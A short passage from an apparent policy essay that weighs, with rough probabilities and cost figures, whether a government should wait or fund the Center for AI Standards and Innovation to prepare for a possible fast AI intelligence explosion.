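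A government can wait until after December 2026 to decide. If links 1 and 2 come true by the end of 2027, the estimate for the first four links rises from 2.6% to about 9%, well above the 4.8% threshold, though doubts about control would still apply. If AGI does not arrive by then, the government has saved the cost of the programme. Fist and colleagues suggest a similar approach to slowing AI down, in which officials decide in advance which research activities would be too dangerous and act only if laboratories begin them.

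Waiting is also risky, because a fast explosion would leave an unprepared government little time to catch up. Preparation costs little by comparison. Fist and colleagues recommend at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests frontier models. If that money helped only in the 11% of futures where the first three links hold, each year's funding would have to prevent about $800 million of harm in those futures to pay for itself.
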